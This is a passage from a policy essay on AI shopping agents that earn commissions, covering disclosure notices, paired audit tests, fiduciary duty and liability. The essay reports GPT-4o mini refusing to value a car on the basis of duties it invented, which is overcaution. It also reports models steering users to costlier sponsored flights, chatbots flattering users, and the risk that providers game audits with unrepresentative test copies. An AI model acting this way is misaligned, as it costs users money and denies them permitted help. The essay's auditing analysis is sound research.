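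Both warnings about agreement made people trust the chatbot somewhat less and consider it less objective. They did not significantly change how far people thought they were in the right, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends. Any such effect would be small, but for most of these comparisons the data can't rule out one just above the minimum the researchers considered meaningful, so the title slightly overstates the results.

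One explanation is that people accept the general warning but assume it applies to somebody else. Another is that the warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot but not their feeling of being understood, the feeling through which flattery works. A user might agree that assistants flatter people and still order the praised chair. Ibrahim and colleagues ask whether the familiar notice that a chatbot may make mistakes has the same weakness. That notice also applies equally to right and wrong answers. The warnings did make people slightly less inclined to return to the chatbot, which would reduce their exposure, but they were little help with advice people had already received.

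### Confirmation prompts and cookie banners

Article 26 requires more than a label, because an agent with a conflict of interest must stop until the user confirms. Critics of the Digital Fairness Act fear a repeat of the cookie banner, which people click away without reading. Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate the Act for the Greens in the European Parliament, predicted that its off switches for addictive features would be another "stupid" cookie banner, Ströbele Romero reports. Her criticism was not about the rules on agents. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital policy, defended the switches, arguing that many adults enjoy such features and should have a clearly visible choice.

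Domínguez de Olazábal, also writing about the off switches, worries that a badly designed confirmation rule could discredit consumer protection in the same way that cookie consent hurt privacy law. Companies made the consent process tedious, and the public's annoyance then became an argument against the law itself.

Cookie banners are an imperfect comparison for purchasing agents' prompts. Cookie banners block the page people came for and concern data processing that most people can't picture. A purchase prompt shows the seller and price just before the user pays, so people have more reason to read it. But as with cookie banners, the company asking for consent profits when users agree, and the prompts could be frequent.

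Suppose an agent makes 30 purchases a month, each earning a commission, and three of them cost $25 too much. A user who reads every notice and refuses the bad offers saves $75. If the notices become so tedious that the user reads only one in ten, the average saving falls to $7.50. If only the three bad offers triggered a notice and the user read half of those, the average saving would be $37.50. Fewer notices could therefore protect people better, provided the law limited them to the right purchases. The law might require a notice only when the agent had found a cheaper equivalent, but a provider could then avoid notices by having its agent search less, so the law would also need to set a minimum standard of search.

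People approve purchases unread out of trust as well as fatigue. Many delegate because they expect the agent to do the job better than they would, and someone who trusts an agent to compare forty chairs is unlikely to recheck its choice. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research suggesting that people rely more on AI advice when they wrongly think they understand how the system works. A prompt could increase reliance in this way if it made users feel well informed without telling them about the $425 offer.

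### Disclosure for regulators, journalists and other agents

Defenders of disclosure can concede most of this and reply that people other than the user read disclosures too. *Insinuation Anxiety*, another study of how advice recipients respond to a disclosed conflict of interest, grants that disclosure makes oversight easier. Researchers have already used ChatGPT's adverts in this way, creating 91 simulated accounts with different incomes and ethnic backgrounds and collecting 3,602 adverts from 191 advertisers, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. Counting the adverts would have been much harder if the assistant had blended them into its answers.

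Public disclosure has a mixed record in medicine, however. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) reviews what happened when drug companies' payments to US doctors became public. A Massachusetts law reduced prescriptions for several kinds of drugs, but for cheap generics as well as branded versions, so it is hard to tell whether patients benefited. The federal law had little effect on the average payment and led companies to pay more money to fewer doctors. In states that required public posting, payments fell among doctors who had accepted less than $100 and rose among those who had accepted more, so publicity seems to have discouraged only the small conflicts of interest.

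Rival agents can now read disclosures too, and they don't start ignoring notices after seeing many of them. If sellers and providers had to publish commissions in a machine-readable form, a second agent could compare the $450 offer with the $425 one and tell the user what each provider was earning. The shopping agents in the mock shop already avoided products with a sponsored tag. That rule is crude, because the seller who pays a commission may also have the best chair. Sah and Feiler (2020), in *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal*, found that people make a similar mistake, penalising advisors with a disclosed conflict even when their advice is good.

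Sellers would adapt too. Cain's dissertation notes that disclosure rules can lead advisors to avoid the technical conditions that trigger them, even at some cost. The agents that avoided products tagged as sponsored favoured those with "Overall Pick" badges, so a seller might stop paying for placement and find a way to pay for badges. A legal definition of payment would have to cover both placement and badges. The second agent helps only if its own provider has no stake in the sale.

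The failures of disclosure don't make secrecy better. Loewenstein and colleagues, who documented many of them, still think people deserve accurate information, but they worry that legislators will treat disclosure as a substitute for removing the conflict of interest.

### A trial of disclosure

The experiments on human advisors measured how advice changed but did not involve software. The experiments on AI gave the system the same instructions whichever notice people saw. Neither shows what an agent that earns commissions would do to its users after months of notices.

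A trial could randomly assign volunteers to shop with such an agent for six months under one of four arrangements: no notice, a notice that the seller pays, a notice that also gives the amount and the cheapest equivalent offer, or the same notice from an independent service. Within each group, the researchers would keep training the agent to increase sales for half the volunteers and leave it unchanged for the rest.

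For each purchase, the researchers would record the price the agent proposed, the best price available for an equivalent product and the price the user finally paid. The proposed price minus the best price is the agent's bias, and the proposed price minus the price paid is the user's discount. The user's loss is the bias minus the discount, so the researchers could tell whether a notice had failed because the agent pushed harder or because the user ignored it. Comparing the first month with the sixth would measure fatigue. By the rule of thumb used for the earlier trial, detecting a $20 difference in total overpayment with a standard deviation of $200 would take 16 × (200/20)² = 1,600 people in each group. Comparing the two halves within a group would take twice as many people. The researchers could refund the overpayments at the end.

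If the full notice still saved people money in the sixth month, legislators could improve Article 26 just by requiring agents to show the cheaper offer. If the retrained agents had learned to persuade users to ignore the notice, or users had stopped reading it, better wording would not be enough, and legislators would have to ban the commission.

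## Can a duty of loyalty be tested and enforced?

A duty of loyalty is harder to police than a ban on commissions, because the regulator must establish whether a payment changed the advice and cannot tell that from a single purchase. An agent that buys the $450 chair may have favoured the shop that pays its provider, or it may have had good reason to distrust the cheaper one. The regulator needs to know what the agent would have bought if no shop had paid its provider.

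### Paired test purchases

To find out, the regulator can use the same kind of repeated trial as for manipulation, changing only whether one of the sellers of two equivalent chairs pays a commission. Suppose the agent picks that seller's chair in 50 per cent of runs without the commission and 60 per cent with it. The number of runs needed in each condition is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

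where p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives the regulator an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. Here the formula gives 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01 ≈ 384. A slightly more exact version gives 388, so the regulator needs about 390 runs in each condition. Detecting a rise of only 5 points would take about 1,560, while 100 runs would reliably reveal only a difference of about 20 points.

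*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of 23 models. Each model acted as a flight-booking assistant, with instructions that encouraged but did not require it to favour sponsored airlines. The researchers picked the sponsored airlines at random for each run, so a preference for a particular brand could not explain the results. Eighteen models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, although it cost almost twice as much as the alternative.

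In a further experiment, they varied the commission from 1 to 20 per cent and the traveller's wealth from $400 to $200,000, then fitted this model:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β(c₁ − c₂)/w + γrc₂.

Here c₁ is the price of the ordinary flight, c₂ the price of the sponsored one, w the traveller's wealth and r the commission rate. β measures how strongly the assistant responds to the traveller's loss, γ how strongly it responds to the company's gain, and α its general tendency to recommend the sponsored flight. Most models had a high α. They also responded more consistently to the traveller's loss than to the size of the commission, perhaps because they recommended the sponsored flight so often that a bigger commission could make little difference. A law that capped commissions might therefore achieve less than one that banned instructions to favour a partner.

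Courts may find a bias easier to weigh if it is expressed in dollars. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measures a marketing cue's influence on a shopping agent by the extra price it can offset. If the regulator had to raise the price of the seller paying the commission by $12 before the agent went back to choosing that seller half the time, the commission's influence would be worth $12 of the buyer's money. This figure can mislead, because an agent that is insensitive to price will appear to tolerate almost any premium. The agents in that study also strongly favoured whichever option came first, so a fair test has to shuffle the order.

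A regulator that tests a shopping agent by using it as a customer would cannot switch commissions on and off to see whether they affect the agent's choices. It could compare those choices before and after a commission deal begins, but prices and stock may change at the same time. The law could instead require providers to supply a test copy with adjustable commissions. The regulator would then have to check that the copy behaves like the product people use. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT's answers to 117 real shopping questions on its website and through its interface for software developers. For the same question, the two shared on average only 12 per cent of the websites they cited.

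Even the website's answers varied. When the researchers repeated a question there, only about 18 per cent of the products in two answers appeared in both, though the true share is higher because ChatGPT sometimes named the same product differently. One screenshot of a bad recommendation therefore proves little. Regulators in the EU may get better evidence, because the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. Under the Digital Services Act, such services must undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data.

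### Personalisation and updates

A test with one standard shopper can miss a bias that affects only some people. In the flight experiment, the models recommended the sponsored option to 64 per cent of travellers who seemed well off and 49 per cent of those who seemed poor. Suppose a commission raises the selection rate by 10 percentage points, but only for the one user in ten who fears fraud. Across all users, the average rise is 1 point, and detecting it would take about 39,000 runs in each condition. Testing ten types of user separately would take about 3,900 runs in each condition in total, but the regulator would have to think of the right types beforehand.

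Test accounts also lack a real user's long private history, but providers could solve this by running the test on real purchases. The law could require the agent to make a random 1 per cent of purchases without information about commissions and under instructions that favour nobody. If users paid more for equivalent goods in the other 99 per cent, the commercial arrangements would be the likely cause. The test would not detect a bias that training had built into the model, because withholding information would not remove it.

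Updates can make even a careful result out of date. When *Just Ask for a Table* repeated the flight test, GPT-4o recommended the sponsored option 45 per cent of the time, compared with about 71 per cent in the original study, most likely because OpenAI had changed the model without changing its name. Tests can also easily mislead. In the same paper, a limit on the length of the grading model's output at first made one sponsored rate appear to be 4.7 per cent instead of roughly 65. Regulators should therefore publish their test code, and providers should keep old versions of their agents for as long as someone can bring a claim.

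*Audit Me If You Can* (2026) proposes methods that need fewer queries, so auditors could repeat their tests after each update. But frequent tests produce more false alarms. With 20 updates a year and a 5 per cent error rate, an honest provider would have a 64 per cent chance of failing at least once:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

The regulator could wait to act until a version had failed two independent tests, which would reduce the chance of a false alarm to at most 1 in 400 per update. To keep an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real 10-point bias, each test would then need about 500 runs per condition.

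Auditors can also use earlier results to choose each new test. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) found that this detected simulated faults much more often than a fixed plan did. It also warns that people may treat passing a weak audit as proof that a system is sound.

### Instructions, training aims and rejected options

An instruction to favour one seller is strong evidence of disloyalty, but an advisor can be disloyal without one. When Wu and colleagues told models to act only in the customer's interest, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended the sponsored flight more often than before in most of the conditions they tested, frequently more than 90 per cent of the time. A provider could also train its agent to maximise sales and then delete the instruction to favour a seller. Regulators therefore need to see what the training rewarded as well as the instructions.

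Companies resist giving outsiders access to their models, partly to protect trade secrets. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested when that access helps. Extra queries helped auditors more than seeing a simple model's internal workings when they measured how differently it treated two groups. That measurement compares averages, as a commission test does, so a regulator could probably do most of a commission test without internal access. Internal access mattered much more for catching a developer who had submitted a false answer as the model's own, which is a risk whenever the provider supplies the copy being tested.

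Internal access also helped auditors detect lies by large language models, but only the types of lie their detectors had trained on. With the most data and full access, a detector ranked a lie above an honest reply 99 per cent of the time for those types and 67 per cent of the time for new ones, where guessing would give 50 per cent. A regulator should not rely on such a detector to certify that an agent is honest.

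Records of rejected options are more practical. In the audit of shopping advice, searches through ChatGPT's developer interface returned an average of 37 web pages per question, and answers cited about three of them, so the sources a user sees are a poor record of what the system found. A useful log would list every offer with its price and commission, and the versions of the model and instructions. It would also include the agent's questions to the user, because an agent can steer users through what it asks, as *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* points out. If the log shows that the agent found the $425 offer, the provider has to explain why the user never saw it.

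### Loyal Agent Evals and developers' own tests

*Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) turns fiduciary duties into a set of tests for the Stanford Loyal Agents Initiative. The agent receives a written contract with duties to act, be loyal, take care, obey and disclose, together with the user's spending limits and preferences. It then responds to 47 scenarios, 40 about consumers and seven about businesses. In one, it must recommend a television while its provider earns 3 per cent on sales of one brand. Fixed rules check simple points, such as whether the agent asked for confirmation, and a second AI model judges the whole response.

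In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini passed all seven business scenarios and 33 of the consumer ones. It asked for confirmation wherever it should have. It failed the other seven consumer scenarios because it was too cautious. For example, it refused to estimate the value of a 2018 Honda Civic on the grounds that its duties covered only purchases from approved sellers. A provider that feared liability could easily build an agent like this, which would be loyal but not very useful.

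The results provide almost no evidence about conflicts of interest, because only three of the 47 scenarios gave the agent a conflict that the scoring rules could check. The agent passed all three, but one that breached its duty half the time would still do that one time in eight. An earlier version of the scoring also awarded passes for loyalty in scenarios that contained no conflict. Greenwood corrected this and lists other limits. The tests used a general model rather than a working product, did not measure how much the AI judge's verdicts varied, and did not cover long conversations or deliberate attempts to mislead the agent. They also score one response at a time, so they can show that an agent disclosed a commission but not that the commission left its choice unchanged. Adding paired runs, with and without the commission, would fix that.

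Developers' own tests mostly measure how well a model can persuade when asked to. In 2024, Anthropic compared how far people changed their views after reading arguments by Claude and by human writers, and found its best model about as persuasive as the humans. OpenAI tested whether its models could persuade another model to hand over money or say a secret word. In April 2025, it removed persuasion from the risks it tracks most closely under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025.

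Tests for dangerous abilities can warn that a model has one, but they do not measure whether a shopping agent uses it on ordinary customers when its provider earns a commission. The developer also chooses the test and decides what to publish. For a duty of loyalty, it is more useful to test the finished product with the provider's real instructions and payments in place.

### What happened to human advisers

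Only some US states hold stockbrokers to a fiduciary duty. *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2019) used this difference to study sales of deferred annuities, contracts that turn savings into income later in life. The duty raised risk-adjusted returns by 0.25 percentage points, worth about $250 a year on savings of $100,000. It also reduced the entry of affected firms by 16 per cent.

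Whether that fall matters depends on which firms stayed away. A duty that only adds paperwork keeps out good and bad firms alike, while one that makes bad advice more expensive to give improves the advice customers get. Bhattacharya and colleagues found evidence of both effects. Simulations in the version they published in 2025 suggest that a stricter duty would improve advice further.

A federal rule seems to have had a larger effect. In 2016 the US Labor Department extended fiduciary duties to more advisers on retirement savings. The rule took partial effect in 2017, and an appeals court struck it down in 2018. Mark Egan, Shan Ge and Johnny Tang studied it in *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*. InvestmentNews' *Obama-era fiduciary rule cut sales of expensive annuities* reports that sales of high-expense variable annuities fell by 43 per cent more than sales of low-expense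 ones. Investors' average expenses fell by 0.2 percentage points, according to Financial Planning's *Obama-era fiduciary rule made variable annuities cheaper, study finds*, and risk-adjusted returns rose by 0.92 points. Egan and colleagues concluded that investors benefited on average, even allowing for the fall in total sales.

The UK's ban on commissions for retail investment advice had more mixed results. In a 2014 review for the Financial Conduct Authority, the consultancy Europe Economics found that advisers had become less likely to recommend products that used to pay high commissions, and that the charges on those products had fallen. But clients now had to pay for advice directly, and some paid more for it than before. The reform also required advisers to have higher qualifications, so the ban alone does not explain the better advice.

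Access got worse for people with small savings. The Financial Advice Market Review, published by the Treasury and the regulator in 2016, reported that the share of advice firms requiring a portfolio of more than £100,000 rose from 13 per cent in 2013 to 32 per cent in 2015. But losing a conflicted adviser doesn't always leave people worse off. In *Is Conflicted Investment Advice Better than No Advice?*, Chalmers and Reuter studied a retirement plan at Oregon's public universities. After accounting for risk, brokers' clients earned less than they would have in simple funds that adjust their investments to a person's retirement date. When the plan stopped offering brokers, many of the people most likely to have used one chose those funds instead.

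The improvement in quality may carry over to AI better than the loss of access. A human adviser spends hours on each client, so a small account may not cover the cost, whereas one more conversation costs an AI provider very little. But the total cost across a billion users is large, and a provider that lost its commissions might put its best model behind a subscription. People who can't pay would then get a weaker model or one that shows adverts.

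The duty may achieve less with AI advisers than with human ones. Advice about a career or a marriage lacks the measurable expenses and returns of an annuity, and human advisers can lose their licences and may care about professional standards. However, an AI provider can correct every copy of its agent overnight, and a regulator can test that agent far more thoroughly than any broker. The comparison is strongest for AI advice on savings, loans and insurance, where the products and conflicts of interest are much the same.

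### The SEC's withdrawn proposal

In July 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment firms, proposed something close to a duty of loyalty for software. The proposal would have required brokers and investment advisers to examine the technology they used with investors for conflicts of interest. If a conflict put the firm's interests ahead of the investor's, the firm would have had to eliminate it or neutralise its effect, not just disclose it.

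The commissioners approved the proposal by three votes to two, and the industry fought it. Critics objected that it covered almost any method that predicts or guides investment decisions, possibly including a spreadsheet, and that it abandoned the usual reliance on disclosure and consent. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others from the previous leadership. It gave no specific reason in its notice, saying only that it did not intend to issue final rules and would start again with a new proposal if it changed its mind.

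The change of administration seems to have been decisive, since the objections had been public for nearly two years. As a result, nobody learned whether firms could have complied. A narrower proposal could cover only systems that recommend or carry out transactions, and only conflicts that a paired test can measure. That would address the complaint about spreadsheets, but not the objection to going beyond disclosure.

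### Who pays when several companies are involved

Consumer Reports' *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems* describes a three-way relationship between the user, the merchant and the organisation that operates the agent, and makes the operator responsible for loyalty. This is a sensible starting point, but it leaves out the model's developer, who may have caused the disloyal behaviour through training.

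Paired tests can help divide responsibility between the provider and the merchant. The regulator would repeat the test, first replacing the provider's instructions with neutral ones, then replacing the merchant's product descriptions with plain facts.

| Cause of the overpayment | Evidence | Who should bear the cost |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's instructions | The bias disappears under neutral instructions | The provider, and the merchant if it agreed to keep a payment secret |
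| The model's training | The bias remains under neutral instructions and with plain product facts | Whichever company did the training, and the provider if it knew of the bias |
| The merchant's false claims or hidden instructions to the agent | The bias disappears when plain facts replace the merchant's text | The merchant, and the provider if it took no reasonable precautions |
| The user's mistake | The log shows that the agent followed a clear instruction | The user, who may still have a right to return the item |

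If a statute let users claim from the provider, the provider might be unable to recover the money from whoever caused the loss. For example, it might have built its agent on a free model whose developer promised nothing. Leaving the cost with the provider still seems fair in that case, because it chose the model and could have tested it. An agent also usually logs in with its user's credentials, which makes it harder to trace who was responsible. This is one reason Genasci Smith and colleagues want agents to have verified identities.

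It is also hard to tell from statistical evidence which users lost money. Suppose a million people buy one of the two chairs, and a commission raises the share who buy the $450 one from 50 to 60 per cent. The bias has led 100,000 more people to buy that chair, at a total extra cost to them of $2.5 million. But 600,000 people bought it, and nobody can tell which one in six of them would otherwise have bought the cheaper one. A court could divide the $2.5 million equally among all 600,000, giving each about $4.17. It could avoid this problem by making the provider hand over its commissions, as fiduciary law allows. At $18 a chair, they would come to $10.8 million.

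### Whether terms of service can waive the duty

Consumer Reports' *Defining 'Loyalty' for AI Agents* says a provider can act as a fiduciary, as a contractor with limited duties, or as a mere supplier of technology that leaves all the risk to the user. Greenwood examined the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found that none of the companies accepted duties of loyalty. The terms warn people not to rely on the answers for professional advice and limit the company's liability, and paying for a subscription generally doesn't change this.

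Providers of shopping agents could promise loyalty in their contracts, even if the developer of the underlying model promises nothing. Greenwood notes a similar practice in legal software, where suppliers often agree to act as a law firm's confidential agent because the firm's communications might otherwise lose their legal protection. But a voluntary promise of loyalty, like a promise about advertising, lasts only until the provider changes its terms.

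Under a model law that most US states have adopted, a person who makes a mistake while dealing with an automated system can sometimes undo the transaction if the system gave them no chance to correct it, even if the contract says otherwise. The law would help someone who accidentally ordered six chairs, but not the user in the $450 purchase, who made no such mistake and confirmed the order.

The AI AGENT Act's rule against waivers would give a duty of loyalty similar protection, and US investment law offers a precedent. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 voids any term that makes a client waive the adviser's obligations under the Act, but an adviser and client can still agree on a narrow task. A law on AI advisors could likewise let users ask an agent to search only three shops or buy only from a favourite brand, and the agent would owe them loyalty within those limits. The provider could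 not use its terms to get permission to choose the $450 chair for its own benefit.
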